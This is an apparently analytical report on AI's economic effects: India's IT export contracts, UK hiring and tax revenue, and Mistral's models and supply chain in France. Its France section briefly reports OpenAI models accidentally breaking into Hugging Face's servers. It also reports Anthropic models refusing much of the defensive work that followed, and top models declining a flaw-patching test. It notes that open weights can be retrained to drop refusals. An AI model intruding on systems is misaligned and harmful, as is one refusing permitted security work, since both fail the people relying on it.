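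The companies were American and European, but many had engineers in India. Copilot did not lead them to shift hiring there, and if anything, hiring slowed slightly more in India than at headquarters. This is evidence against the hope that AI will make Indian engineers more attractive to employers by helping them work with distant colleagues.

The study doesn't cover TCS or Infosys working for outside clients, and its data end in June 2025, before companies could widely buy more capable coding agents. Dillon also works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though a finding that Copilot reduces hiring is unlikely to be good publicity for the company. The study's results suggest that AI was already reducing recruitment, but that the wider downturn in the occupation explains at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022.

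### An invented contract

This example, with invented numbers, shows how AI could affect a contract. An Indian company has 100 engineers working for a foreign client, which pays $5.4 million a year. With AI, 60 engineers can do the same work. The client negotiates a 30% discount, and the Indian company pays $0.3 million to a foreign AI provider.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 100 | 60 |
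| Payment from the client | $5.4m | $3.78m |
| Payment to the AI provider | None | $0.3m |
| Net foreign earnings | $5.4m | $3.48m |

India's net foreign earnings from the contract fall by $1.92 million, or 36%. If prices and AI costs per job stay the same, the company needs 55% more work to restore its foreign earnings (5.4 ÷ 3.48 ≈ 1.55) and 67% more to employ 100 engineers again (100 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.67).

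Most of the loss comes from the discount, which saves the client $1.62 million, more than five times what the AI provider receives. Even if the AI were free, the company would need 43% more work to restore its earnings. If the discount were 15% and the AI bill stayed the same, it would need only 26% more.

The evidence for these assumptions is uneven:

- The starting price of $54,000 per engineer is realistic. Nasscom's figures imply revenue of about $53,000 per employee across the industry.
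- No study of Indian firms has found anything close to a 40% cut in the staff needed for existing work. Raymond and Dillon found large falls in hiring but no change in total technical staff. Newer tools are stronger, so 60 engineers for 100 is better read as a possible future than as a description of 2026.
- Clients are pressing for discounts, but the public evidence doesn't say whether 30% is typical.
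- The AI bill comes to $5,000 a year for each remaining engineer. It could be much lower for an engineer who occasionally asks for help with code and much higher for one who runs several AI agents all day. The RBI's monthly trade table puts all imported services on one line, so it doesn't show what India pays AI companies.
- A 55% rise in volume is possible but would take time. At the 12.8% growth in the balance-of-payments figure, software exports take between three and four years to grow that much. At the 3.6% growth of the ten largest listed companies, they would take about twelve.

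Export income is easier to restore than jobs. If the company in the example won 60% more work, it would earn $5.57 million abroad, slightly more than at the start, but employ only 96 engineers. Something similar may already have happened in back-office work. World Bank (2026) reports that fast adoption of AI there accompanied both job losses among younger workers with upper-middle skills and a surge in exports.

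### Where new work could come from

Indian companies are also selling AI services, such as connecting a model to a bank's old databases. Nasscom puts AI revenue at $10–12 billion for the year to March 2026, or 3–4% of the industry's total. TCS alone reports annualized AI revenue of $3.1 billion, but EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that companies define AI revenue differently. Some of this revenue probably replaces older contracts with the same clients, so not all of it is extra income.

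Multinationals' Indian offices are a better reason for optimism. Business Standard calculates that sales at the ten largest listed IT companies fell from 71.9% of the value of India's software exports in the year to March 2018 to 45.8% in the year to March 2026, even as exports grew quickly. The newspaper suggests that multinationals are moving work into their own offices in India, and Axis Bank also finds that these offices are growing faster than the IT companies. Weak results at TCS or Infosys are therefore a weaker guide to Indian employment than they once were. A programmer who leaves Infosys for an American bank's office in Hyderabad still earns India foreign currency. But these offices belong to the sort of company that Raymond and Dillon studied, so they may not keep hiring at the same rate.

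AI could also help small firms. A firm with ten programmers can rent the same models as TCS and bid for work that used to need a much larger team. Nearly half of the firms in Mishra and colleagues' sample were small or very small by revenue, and most firms of all sizes reported productivity gains. Higher productivity doesn't guarantee new foreign clients, however, and existing clients can rent the same models themselves. Only 4% of the firms had trained more than half of their staff in AI skills.

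The most prominent attempt to win new work is TCS's partnership with Anthropic. IANS's *TCS to empower 50,000 associates with Claude AI* (2026) reports that TCS will give Claude to 50,000 employees and set up a business unit to sell services based on it, with early access to new models. TCS expects to help banks, insurers and other regulated companies move AI projects from trials into everyday use. Its British life and pensions business, Diligenta, which serves more than 22 million customers, will also use Claude.

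This plan is sensible for TCS because large, heavily regulated clients often need help using AI safely, and TCS knows their systems. If the AI work brings in new projects, TCS could do better with Claude than before. However, the announcement gives only the number of employees who will get Claude, not the new revenue TCS expects from them.

### Customers and casualties

An Indian IT company can hardly refuse to buy AI, even if AI is shrinking its market. If TCS refused and Infosys didn't, Infosys could offer the client in the example a 30% discount, and TCS would have to match it while still paying 100 engineers. Each company is better off adopting AI than being the only one without it, but if they all adopt it and total demand doesn't grow enough, the industry earns less than before.

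The clients gain most clearly, because competition among suppliers pushes prices down. Anthropic and its American competitors gain whenever a supplier adopts their models, and they can also sell directly to the clients. TCS plans to contribute reusable tools to the ecosystem around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. These tools, for tasks such as deciding insurance claims, may win TCS business, but they could also let clients do those tasks later with fewer TCS staff.

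Shareholders in Indian companies have so far had mixed results. TCS kept its operating margin at 24% and Infosys kept its at 21% in the July–September quarter, partly through AI-led productivity, according to *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Profit can still fall when the margin is steady. In the invented contract, a 24% margin yields $1.3 million at the original price but only $0.9 million after the discount. Investors seem to expect lower profits, since shares in the companies BNP Paribas covers had fallen by about 23% in 2026 before the latest results. The engineers who remain are in a stronger position, because each brings in $58,000 after the AI bill instead of $54,000. They might be able to negotiate higher pay, while the other 40 depend on new work.

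Exporters that rely on foreign models also take on a new risk of losing access to them. TCS announced its partnership on 11 June, the day before the US order against Anthropic. The order would have done TCS little harm because the older models stayed available. A wider cut-off would be much worse for an exporter that had already reduced its staff, because 60 engineers without AI can't do the work of 100, and the client would still expect the work at the lower price.

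### What India's own AI programme provides

The Indian government's main response is the IndiaAI Mission, a programme with a budget of about 10,000 crore rupees ($1.14 billion), equal to about two days of India's software exports. According to Singh and Sengupta, it combines public investment in compute with support for private firms that develop open, multilingual AI tools.

Sarvam is the best-known of these firms. Its models can help an Odia-speaking farmer use a government service or a bank answer customers in Tamil, so India has good reason to want its own models. But Sarvam's models are less useful to an engineer in Pune who maintains an American insurer's software and needs the best coding model available.

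A supercomputer financed by the United Arab Emirates would add computing capacity in India. That could make it easier for Indian researchers and companies to train and run models without sending their data abroad. But the project would rely on foreign capital and, almost certainly, foreign chips, so US export rules could still affect repairs and expansion. The strongest general-purpose models would also remain foreign, even if they ran in an Indian data centre.

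Singh and Sengupta conclude that India is better placed in data, compute and setting its own norms than in controlling AI models. In their formal model, a country's control over its AI models depends partly on the product of its data and compute capacities, so a large investment in one achieves little if the other is weak. They also warn that India lacks a coordinated way to update AI models and correct their faults after release, so a model that is Indian at launch could gradually become dependent on foreign services.

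Domestic models would recover little of the lost export income. In the invented contract, a free Indian model as good as the foreign one would reduce the $1.92 million loss by $0.3 million. The client would still want its discount because the work now takes fewer people. The IndiaAI Mission can make India less dependent on access to foreign models, but India's exporters will also need new clients and products that they don't sell by the hour.

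### Workers who use no AI

Most Indians don't do the kind of office work that AI threatens. The World Bank considers South Asia's workforce as a whole to have limited exposure to AI, because so many people do farm or manual work. These workers can still be affected if the software industry earns less.

The most direct effect is on local spending. Software engineers in Bengaluru and Hyderabad pay for drivers, cooks, restaurant meals and new flats, so drivers, cooks, restaurant staff and construction workers lose income when companies hire fewer engineers. Graduates who would once have joined TCS may also take other office jobs, leaving fewer for people with less education.

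The exchange rate could spread the effect much further. According to BasisPoint Insight's *Services Cushion India’s BoP as Trade Gap, FPI Outflows Bite* (2026), India imported $337.3 billion more in goods than it exported in the year to March 2026, and paid for most of the difference with services exports and money sent home by Indians abroad. India's current account deficit was only $25.2 billion, or 0.6% of GDP. A 10% fall in software exports would add about $20 billion to that deficit if nothing else changed. If the whole industry lost 36% of its export income, as in the invented contract, the deficit would approach $100 billion, or more than 2% of GDP.

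There is no sign of such a fall yet. India's surplus in services trade rose from $47.9 billion in April–June 2025 to $52.2 billion a year later, according to the Reserve Bank of India. webindia123's *India's services exports rise 7.2% to USD 39.3 billion in September* (2026) reported that growth in services exports slowed from 13.7% in August to 7.2% in September, but one month is too little to establish a trend.

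A large fall in exports would probably weaken the rupee. IT companies would get some relief, because they earn mostly foreign currency and pay most of their staff in rupees. In the year to March 2026, the ten largest listed companies' revenue grew by 3.6% in dollars but 8% in rupees. A bus driver paid in rupees would not benefit in this way and would pay more for imported fuel.

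## The United Kingdom: jobs, tax revenue and public services built on foreign AI

British companies buy about 15% of India's software exports, so they gain when AI makes that work cheaper. But Britain also has many office workers, and its government relies heavily on taxing their pay. When a British employer uses an American AI service instead of hiring someone, money that would have gone to British wages and taxes can go abroad. British employers have been hiring fewer people since 2022, especially for junior jobs that AI could partly do, though AI is only one of the likely reasons.

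### How economists measure exposure to AI

A job's exposure is the share of its work that AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually break an occupation into tasks, score each task and combine the scores. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, counts a task as exposed if AI could do it in about half the time a person takes (interview in Singh, 2026, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*). If six of a claims handler's ten tasks are exposed, the occupation scores 60%. A firm's score is the average for its staff.

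*Beyond Automation* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score about 1.5 million tasks from 193,497 British civil service job adverts. The model made it practical to cover that many tasks, but any mistakes it makes about what AI can do end up in the scores.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published the most quoted international figures on jobs' exposure to AI in 2024. It starts from a ranking of occupations by how closely the abilities they need match what AI can do, and calls those in the upper half highly exposed. It then assesses whether AI is more likely to help the worker or replace them, based on factors such as how serious mistakes would be, the need to meet people in person and the training required. Judges and telephone salespeople are both highly exposed, for example, but AI is more likely to replace the salespeople, because few countries would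 let it decide verdicts.

| Share of jobs | Highly exposed, AI more likely to help | Highly exposed, AI more likely to replace | All highly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Emerging economies | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% |

The 60% is the share of workers in rich countries whose occupations are in the upper half of the ranking, not the share of work that AI can do. Within Britain, London is the most exposed region because it has so much knowledge-intensive work, according to GLA Economics (2026), the research unit of London's city government.

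We can't predict job losses from exposure alone. In *Generative AI*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Egan (2026) describes four effects: AI can make workers more productive, replace them, create new tasks, and move jobs between industries. Only replacement removes jobs directly, and the other effects can offset it. A junior financial analyst who mostly collects data might lose the job to AI, while a senior portfolio manager at the same firm uses AI to test more scenarios.

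The effect on pay also depends on which tasks AI takes over, so pay could rise in one job and fall in another with the same exposure score. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* describes how a human resources specialist's job improves when AI does the paperwork and the specialist spends the day on difficult staff disputes. Fewer people can do that job, so its pay tends to rise. When AI does the hard parts, as it can for some junior software engineers, more people can do the remaining work and pay falls.

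### What has happened to British hiring

King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025) summarises Klein Teeselink's study of British firms, which used millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. He compared firms and occupations highly exposed to AI with less exposed ones, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The two groups followed similar trends until the release and gradually diverged afterwards.

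Highly exposed firms reduced employment by 4.5% on average. Junior jobs fell by 5.8% and accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The firms also became 16.3 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies. Average pay at these firms rose by more than £1,300, largely because they had fewer juniors to bring the average down. In highly exposed occupations, postings fell by 23.4% and advertised salaries by 6.3%. Postings fell most for software engineers and data analysts, and rose slightly for sales representatives. High-paying firms cut employment by 9.6%, while employment at low-paying firms hardly changed.

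Two Bank of England staff members found a similar pattern in online job adverts. Egan found that new postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by almost 40% since mid-2022, more than twice the fall in the least exposed fifth. Schlicht (2026), in *Canaries in the column?*, combined several exposure measures and found falls of 15% in the most exposed third of occupation groups, 10% in the middle third and 6% in the least exposed. Adverts for customer service jobs fell by 23%. The figures differ partly because Egan counts from near the peak of the hiring boom, while Schlicht uses adverts from 2023 to early 2026.

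Most employers say AI has not changed how many people they employ. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, up from 12% in late 2023. Around half of businesses reported no effect on headcount. Medium-sized businesses were the most likely to report a reduction, at just under 7%. ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption* reports a British Chambers of Commerce survey in which 95% of small and medium-sized firms using AI said it had not affected the size of their workforce over the past year.

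A third survey produced a very different result. The Policy Institute at King's College London questioned 506 decision-makers at British businesses in April 2026, and about a fifth said AI had already led them to reduce hiring or make people redundant, as HRreview's *Public fears AI job losses as entry-level roles come under pressure* reported. Among larger organisations, nearly three in ten said so. But almost all of these employers already used AI, compared with a third of businesses in the ONS survey, so they are not typical. The question also included reduced hiring, which a firm can do for a year or two before its headcount visibly falls. I trust the ONS more on how common AI-related cuts are, but its question probably misses some of the reduction in hiring.

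Total employment shows even less sign of an AI effect. British Progress' *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* found that employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by 5–10%, depending on the measure, while employment in the least exposed, such as bricklaying and street cleaning, had fallen by 2–4%. This is consistent with the fall in postings, because an occupation can grow while hiring fewer people if few enough leave. But these figures do rule out large net job losses from AI in exposed occupations by March 2026, when the data end.

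### Whether AI is the cause

Employers had several other reasons to hire less. In April 2025 the government raised employers' national insurance, a tax on wages, from 13.8% to 15% and lowered the salary at which it starts from £9,100 to £5,000. The Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, a regular survey of firms, found that some had cut staff in response, and that more firms blamed this tax than the higher minimum wage.

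However, the tax rise is a poor explanation for the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs. It came more than two years after the gap began to open. It also added most, as a share of salary, to the cost of low-paid work, whereas Klein Teeselink found the biggest falls in high-paid work. The rise added about £930 a year to the cost of a £35,000 job, or 2.6% of the salary, and about £690 to a £15,000 part-time job, or 4.6%.

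Interest rates fit the timing much better. The Bank of England raised its main rate from 0.1% in December 2021 to 5.25% in August 2023, and ChatGPT appeared about halfway through that period. Technology and finance firms, which employ many AI-exposed workers, had also hired heavily during the pandemic boom. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) and the study by Iscenko and Millet both date the decline to before ChatGPT's release. Klein Teeselink's British data show no such early decline, which supports his argument, but they begin only in 2021, so the baseline is less than two years of unusually strong hiring.

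Remote work is another possible cause. Schlicht cites Lambert and Schindler's argument that working from home makes juniors harder to train, so firms hire fewer of them. The industries that shifted most to remote work are finance, information technology and professional services, which are also among the most exposed to AI. Schlicht therefore considers it too early to say how much AI contributed. Her correlation also rests on just 26 occupation groups and disappears when she compares whole industries. She attributes the disappearance to the mix of jobs within each industry, which is plausible because an accountancy firm and a building-services company can fall under the same heading.

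London has the workforce most exposed to AI and, according to Koopman's *'AI is not killing all these jobs'* (2026), the fastest decline in hiring of any major British city. But LinkedIn's UK head told Koopman that AI was not the main cause. LinkedIn is now studying the causes with a government unit, but their first paper, *A snapshot of entry-level hiring in the UK* (AI & the Future of Work Unit, 2026), only gives an initial description of hiring data.

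Klein Teeselink is cautious about his results. He thinks firms may be hiring fewer people because they don't know whether they will need them in a few years, not because AI already does the work. A related finding from King's supports this. Job postings fell more in countries where the law makes it harder to dismiss people, which makes hiring mistakes more expensive. If he is right, some of the hiring could return once firms know what AI can do, or it could fall further if they find they don't need the staff.

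AI has probably reduced junior hiring in exposed British occupations, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the overall slump, since vacancies nearly halved from their 2022 peak and adverts also fell for jobs with little exposure to AI. The best evidence that AI has some effect of its own comes from outside these British studies. Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub Copilot, which used the dates of contract reviews to separate the effect of AI from business conditions, also found less hiring and no extra layoffs. In November 2026 Clare Lombardelli, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said the British job market as a whole was cooling through weak hiring, not firing. Young people make up about 40% of the unemployed, according to Financial News' *Lombardelli says UK jobs market is cooling through weak hiring, not firing* (2026).

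### What the Treasury loses when a job goes

Britain taxes a job in three ways. At 2026–27 rates, outside Scotland, a £35,000 salary produces the following:

| Tax | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | 20% of pay above £12,570 | £4,486 |
| Employee's national insurance | 8% of pay above £12,570 | £1,794 |
| Employer's national insurance | 15% of pay above £5,000 | £4,500 |
| Total | | £10,780 |

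The job costs the employer £39,500 in salary and employer national insurance, not counting pension contributions. If an American company's AI service can do the same work for £5,000 a year, the employer saves £34,500. The effect on tax depends on who ends up with that money.

If the employer keeps it as profit, the Treasury takes 25% in corporation tax, or £8,625. It has then lost £2,155, about a fifth of what the job used to yield. A small company with profits under £50,000 pays only 19%, which would bring in £6,555. For a company paying the main rate, the tax recovered is

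0.25 × (£39,500 − P),

where P is the price of the AI service. Each extra £1,000 on the price costs the Treasury £250. Even if the service were free, the formula gives £9,875, which is less than £10,780, because Britain taxes this job more heavily than it taxes the profit from removing it. (It could collect more if the company paid dividends to British shareholders.)

If the provider charged £39,500, Britain would recover almost no tax revenue. The employer would save nothing, so it would have no extra profit to tax. The provider pays British corporation tax only on the profits of its British operations, which can be small if it runs the model and signs the contract elsewhere. Britain's 2% digital services tax wouldn't help much, since it applies to search engines, social media and online marketplaces.

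Banks and insurers are a partial exception because most of what they sell is exempt from VAT, so they can't reclaim all the VAT they owe on services from abroad. If a bank could reclaim none of it and paid £39,500 for the AI service including VAT, £6,583 of that would go to the Treasury.

The employer might also have to pass the saving on to its customers through lower prices. That would leave no extra profit to tax, but British customers would have £34,500 more to spend. If they spent all of it on services provided by British workers, it would pay for a job with a salary of about £30,700, which would yield about £8,900 in tax. That is close to the best case, because people also save some of their money and spend some on imports. If the customers are abroad, as many clients of London's banks and law firms are, the saving may never be spent in Britain.

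| Who gets the £34,500 | Tax recovered | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| Employer, as profit | £8,625 | £2,155 |
| British customers | Up to about £8,900 | About £1,900 or more |
| Foreign customers | Almost nothing | Close to £10,780 |
| Foreign AI provider | Almost nothing | Close to £10,780 |

Lower prices can also save some of the jobs if customers order enough extra work, as with the invented Indian contract. But Klein Teeselink notes that economists know little about which occupations would see demand grow that much.

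### Who is likely to keep the saving

Competition will probably keep the provider from taking the whole saving. A provider that asked £39,500 for work a rival would do for £5,000 would lose the customer. Prices have also been falling, even for Anthropic's restricted Mythos models, and some open-weight models are far cheaper than closed ones. Most of the saving should therefore go to employers at first. Competition will then make them pass much of it on to customers, as in the Indian software industry. This will happen quickly in call centres, which bid for contracts on price, and more slowly in law firms whose clients seldom switch.

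Providers could charge more where only one or two models can do the work, or where a company has built its systems around a single model and switching would be expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading AI companies financially fragile because they invest far more than they earn and depend on investors' confidence. If investors lost that confidence, providers might have to raise prices, but only a large rise would change the result. If the price were £15,000 instead of £5,000, the Treasury would still recover £6,125.

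The effect on the Treasury depends more on what happens to the worker than on the price of the AI. If the worker finds another £35,000 job that would otherwise have stayed empty, the Treasury recovers its £10,780 and also keeps the corporation tax. If the worker stays unemployed, basic benefits can cost roughly another £5,000 a year.

The sums are small so far. If 100,000 such jobs disappeared, the Treasury would lose £1.1 billion before recovering anything, compared with around £500 billion a year from income tax and national insurance. Egan notes that in long-run scenarios, AI displaces anywhere from zero to about eight million British jobs. Losing eight million jobs that pay £35,000 would reduce tax revenue by £86 billion, but in most of the forecasts he reviews, new jobs and higher productivity make up for much of the displacement. Employers are cutting hiring rather than existing staff,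 so any loss would build up gradually, with tax receipts growing more slowly than the government expected.

The calculation is different when the government is the employer. A department that replaces a £35,000 post with a £5,000 AI service saves £34,500, while the Treasury loses £10,780 in tax that the state was in effect paying to itself, so the public finances gain £23,720. This gives ministers a strong reason to buy AI for public services, even if the money goes to an American company.

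### Public services that use foreign AI

The government has signed general agreements with three American providers.

| Provider | Agreement | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Memorandum, February 2025 | Using Claude in public services; AI security research |
| OpenAI | Memorandum, July 2025 | Possible uses in justice, education, defence and security; investment in data centres; sharing technical information with AISI |
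| Google | Cloud agreement, July 2025; memorandum with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Replacing old government IT; training up to 100,000 civil servants; scientific tools and safety research |

Some of this has led to actual services. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the main government website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Anthropic's engineers were to work alongside civil servants so that the government could later maintain the system itself. In October 2025 the Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 of its staff to use ChatGPT. Civil servants in many departments have tried Microsoft's Copilot, which also relies on American models. Participants in a trial of 20,000 civil servants reported that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, though people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

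In health and defence, the government's largest contracts are for data systems and cloud computing rather than chatbots. Palantir, the American company that France is replacing at its domestic intelligence agency, leads a seven-year contract worth up to £330 million to connect data across the National Health Service in England. The Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million cloud contract with Google in September 2025.

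The memoranda are not legally binding, so Britain could not have used them to make Anthropic keep Fable 5 running in June 2026. Commercial contracts are binding but offer little protection against this kind of withdrawal. A buyer can demand notice, compensation or help with moving to another supplier if the provider fails to deliver, but in June Anthropic was obeying an order from its own government. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies' plans for supplier failure did not cover this case, and that business and government customers in allied countries lost access with no contractual remedy. They still recommend asking for notice and transition terms, along with using two independent suppliers and regularly rehearsing a switch to an open-weight model in a British data centre.

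The harm from a withdrawal would depend on how hard the service is to replace. If the Ministry of Justice lost ChatGPT, its staff could draft letters with another model or by hand. The GOV.UK assistant could probably move to another model after some testing. Replacing a system that links hospitals' records would take years, even though it needs no frontier model. Google could not turn off the defence cloud remotely, because it designed the system to run without a connection to the internet or to Google. However, the Ministry of Defence would eventually need Google's updates and spare parts.

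### What Britain has of its own

Chatham House describes three kinds of compute in the government's AI plan: machines that the state owns or allocates, private machines in Britain, and machines in partner countries. The government is not trying to do everything at home, and Chatham House considers fully homegrown AI economically and practically unrealistic for Britain.

The state is nevertheless spending more on AI than before. In April 2026, the Sovereign AI Unit, which the government set up in 2025, began investing £500 million in British AI companies. A separate £1.1 billion hardware plan includes £750 million for a national supercomputer in 2030. Together these make up the £1.6 billion that a minister mentioned in the House of Lords during the June withdrawal. Britain's public AI computing capacity also grew roughly tenfold in the year after January 2025, mostly because of Isambard-AI,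 a supercomputer in Bristol.

Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, a normal size for frontier work in 2026, needs 130 to 180 megawatts and costs $3–5 billion. If computing power were proportional to electricity, a training run that took such a cluster three months would take Isambard-AI 6.5 to 9 years. This comparison is rough because chips differ in efficiency, but no plausible correction would make Isambard-AI suitable for frontier training. The largest American clusters are also much bigger than 100,000 chips.

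It is big enough for smaller models, and a group of British companies is using it to build a national open-weight model, due in late 2026. Such a model could handle confidential government documents, and nobody abroad could withdraw it once the weights were on British machines, though new chips for those machines would still have to come from Nvidia. The model is much less likely to replace the best American models for difficult programming or cyber defence.

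A national model would also do little for tax revenue if competition keeps AI cheap. In the example above, it would keep the £5,000 fee in Britain, but employers or customers would get the larger sum, the £34,500 saving, wherever the model came from. A British competitor would be worth a lot to the Treasury only if foreign providers could otherwise charge close to £39,500, and then mainly because it would force them to charge less.

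### Whether safety testing buys access or influence

Britain's most unusual asset is AISI, since few other governments have a team that can test frontier models as thoroughly. Woodward and Rogoyski think the remaining gaps for a country as well resourced as Britain are mainly diplomatic rather than technological. AISI is an obvious strength for Britain to bring to negotiations.

The work of the AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to give Britain some influence over how safe the models are. OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards, and that some had led to fixes. AISI also worked on the safeguards for Fable 5. Stronger safeguards benefit Britain directly, because attackers anywhere can use a badly protected model.

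There is much less evidence that AISI helps British users get the models. The best evidence is that Anthropic promised Mythos Preview to British banks a few days before reports of similar plans for the rest of Europe. But Anthropic had good commercial reasons to serve London's banks early, since the city is a major financial centre. AISI's work also did not win British companies an exemption in June.

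AISI's bargaining position is weak because Britain can't credibly threaten to stop testing. If it stopped, Britain would lose its early view of the most dangerous models, while CAISI, the American government's centre, could still test them. The developers would lose AISI's expertise and the credibility of a second government's tests, but they could release their models without either. The US government, not the companies that AISI helps, also decides whether to cut off foreigners.

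Britain could try to make the exchange explicit by asking the companies to guarantee a list of British hospitals, banks and utilities access to any model AISI works on. The companies might agree, since they would give up little. But the guarantee would not survive another order like the one in June without a promise from Washington as well.

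## France: how far a national AI company reduces dependence

Google bought Britain's DeepMind, but France's leading AI company, Mistral, is still independent. It trains large general-purpose models and publishes the weights of many of them. Since October 2026, French organisations have been able to download a fairly capable French model that no foreign government can withdraw. But this model is well behind the best American ones, and Mistral trained it on American chips.

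### Mistral's money and computers

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two researchers from Meta. In September 2026 the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. According to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, no European technology company had completed a larger equity round.

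Samsung, the South Korean electronics company, led Mistral's €3 billion round. One of the co-leads was the Scaleup Europe Fund, a fund of about €5 billion that the European Commission set up so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, had led the previous round in September 2025, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. It invested again, as did Nvidia, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and several American venture funds. Since €3 billion buys only about 14% of a company worth €21 billion, no investor can have gained control through this round alone. The French government can also block non-European takeovers in sensitive fields such as AI, so a repeat of the DeepMind sale would need its consent.

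Mistral's sales are growing quickly from a low base. The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year* reports that annualised revenue passed $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier. That figure is one month's sales multiplied by 12, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*, so Mistral sold about $33 million that month. In April, Mistral forecast sales of $80 million a month by the end of the year (Deutscher, 2026, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*). A quarter at that rate would bring in $240 million, about 2.4% of what Anthropic spent on compute alone in the third quarter of 2026.

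Mistral also builds its own data centres, which is unusual for a company of its size. VentureBeat describes a €4 billion programme in France and Sweden, with targets of 200 megawatts by 2027 and one gigawatt by 2030. A 40-megawatt site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, has been used to train models since early 2026. Mistral has borrowed some of the money. TechCentral.ie's *French start-up Mistral raises $830m for data centre in Paris* (2026) reports $830 million of debt for a site that will hold thousands of Nvidia chips.

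The programme's budget of €4 billion ($4.66 billion) is too small for its targets. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it pays for about 120 megawatts. The full gigawatt would cost nearly eleven times what Mistral raised in September, so the company will need partners or much higher revenue.

### Large 4 beside the American and Chinese leaders

Mistral released a preview of its best model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. It trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. Training took roughly two months, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. A normal frontier cluster has 100,000 chips, about 26 times as many as Mistral used.

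The Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, gives the fairest overall comparison. Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing company that runs it, published the scores below on 27 October, except for Large 4's. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reported that score on 9 November from a slightly updated version of the index.

| Model | Country | Weights published? | Score |
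|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | No | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | No | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | United States | No | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Not yet on 27 October | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | United States | No | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | China | Yes | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Yes | 26 |

Mistral's Large 4 scores less than half what Opus 5.5 does, and ten points less than Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Large 4 is still the best model from outside the United States and China, as Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The preview scored 38 in that report, but on an older and easier version of the index, so comparing that score with Large 4's current one doesn't show a decline.

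An index score can't be converted into a lag in months. The nearest estimate, which predates Large 4, is AISI's finding that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks in mid-2026. Large 4 also trails the best Chinese open-weight models on the index, so its general lag behind American models is probably longer.

Mistral does better at coding. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, Large 4 scores 41%, about the same as GLM-5.3, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9% (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts, raised Large 4's score from the preview's 28%.

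Mistral's claim to have the best open-weight model for coding is less secure. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's changes, Mistral reports 19.7% for Large 4 and 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Two days earlier, Artificial Analysis had reported 28% for the October version of the DeepSeek model and 46% for Opus 5.5. Different test setups or versions probably explain why the two DeepSeek scores differ by about nine points, but with differences that large, Mistral's 0.4-point lead is weak evidence that its model is better.

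Large 4 scores 51% on a general cyber index in a chart from Mistral's release, behind two Chinese open-weight models at 56% and 57%, although Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that it was the best open-weight model for cyber work. It has the highest score of any model, 82%, on a test of reproducing a real flaw and then patching it. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra get almost no points on that test because they decline to attempt it.

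Such refusals hampered Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's models broke into its servers by accident. Its staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, so they switched to an open-weight Chinese model. A French company in the same position could now use Mistral's Large 4. But attackers can download Large 4 too. Mistral reports that it refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but Maier notes that anyone with the weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

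### Which parts of the supply are French

Having a French model company removes one foreign supplier from a chain that still contains several others.

| Layer | Main suppliers | What the United States could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, using factories in Taiwan and Dutch lithography machines | Refuse licences for new chips and replacements |
| Mistral's data centres | Mistral, in France and Sweden | Little, once the chips are installed |
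| Other cloud services | Mostly Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Order the companies to stop service or hand over data |
| Electricity in France | Mainly French nuclear reactors | Almost nothing |
| Model | Mistral | Nothing to copies already downloaded |
| Investors | South Korean, Dutch, French, American and others | Put pressure on American shareholders, who don't control Mistral |

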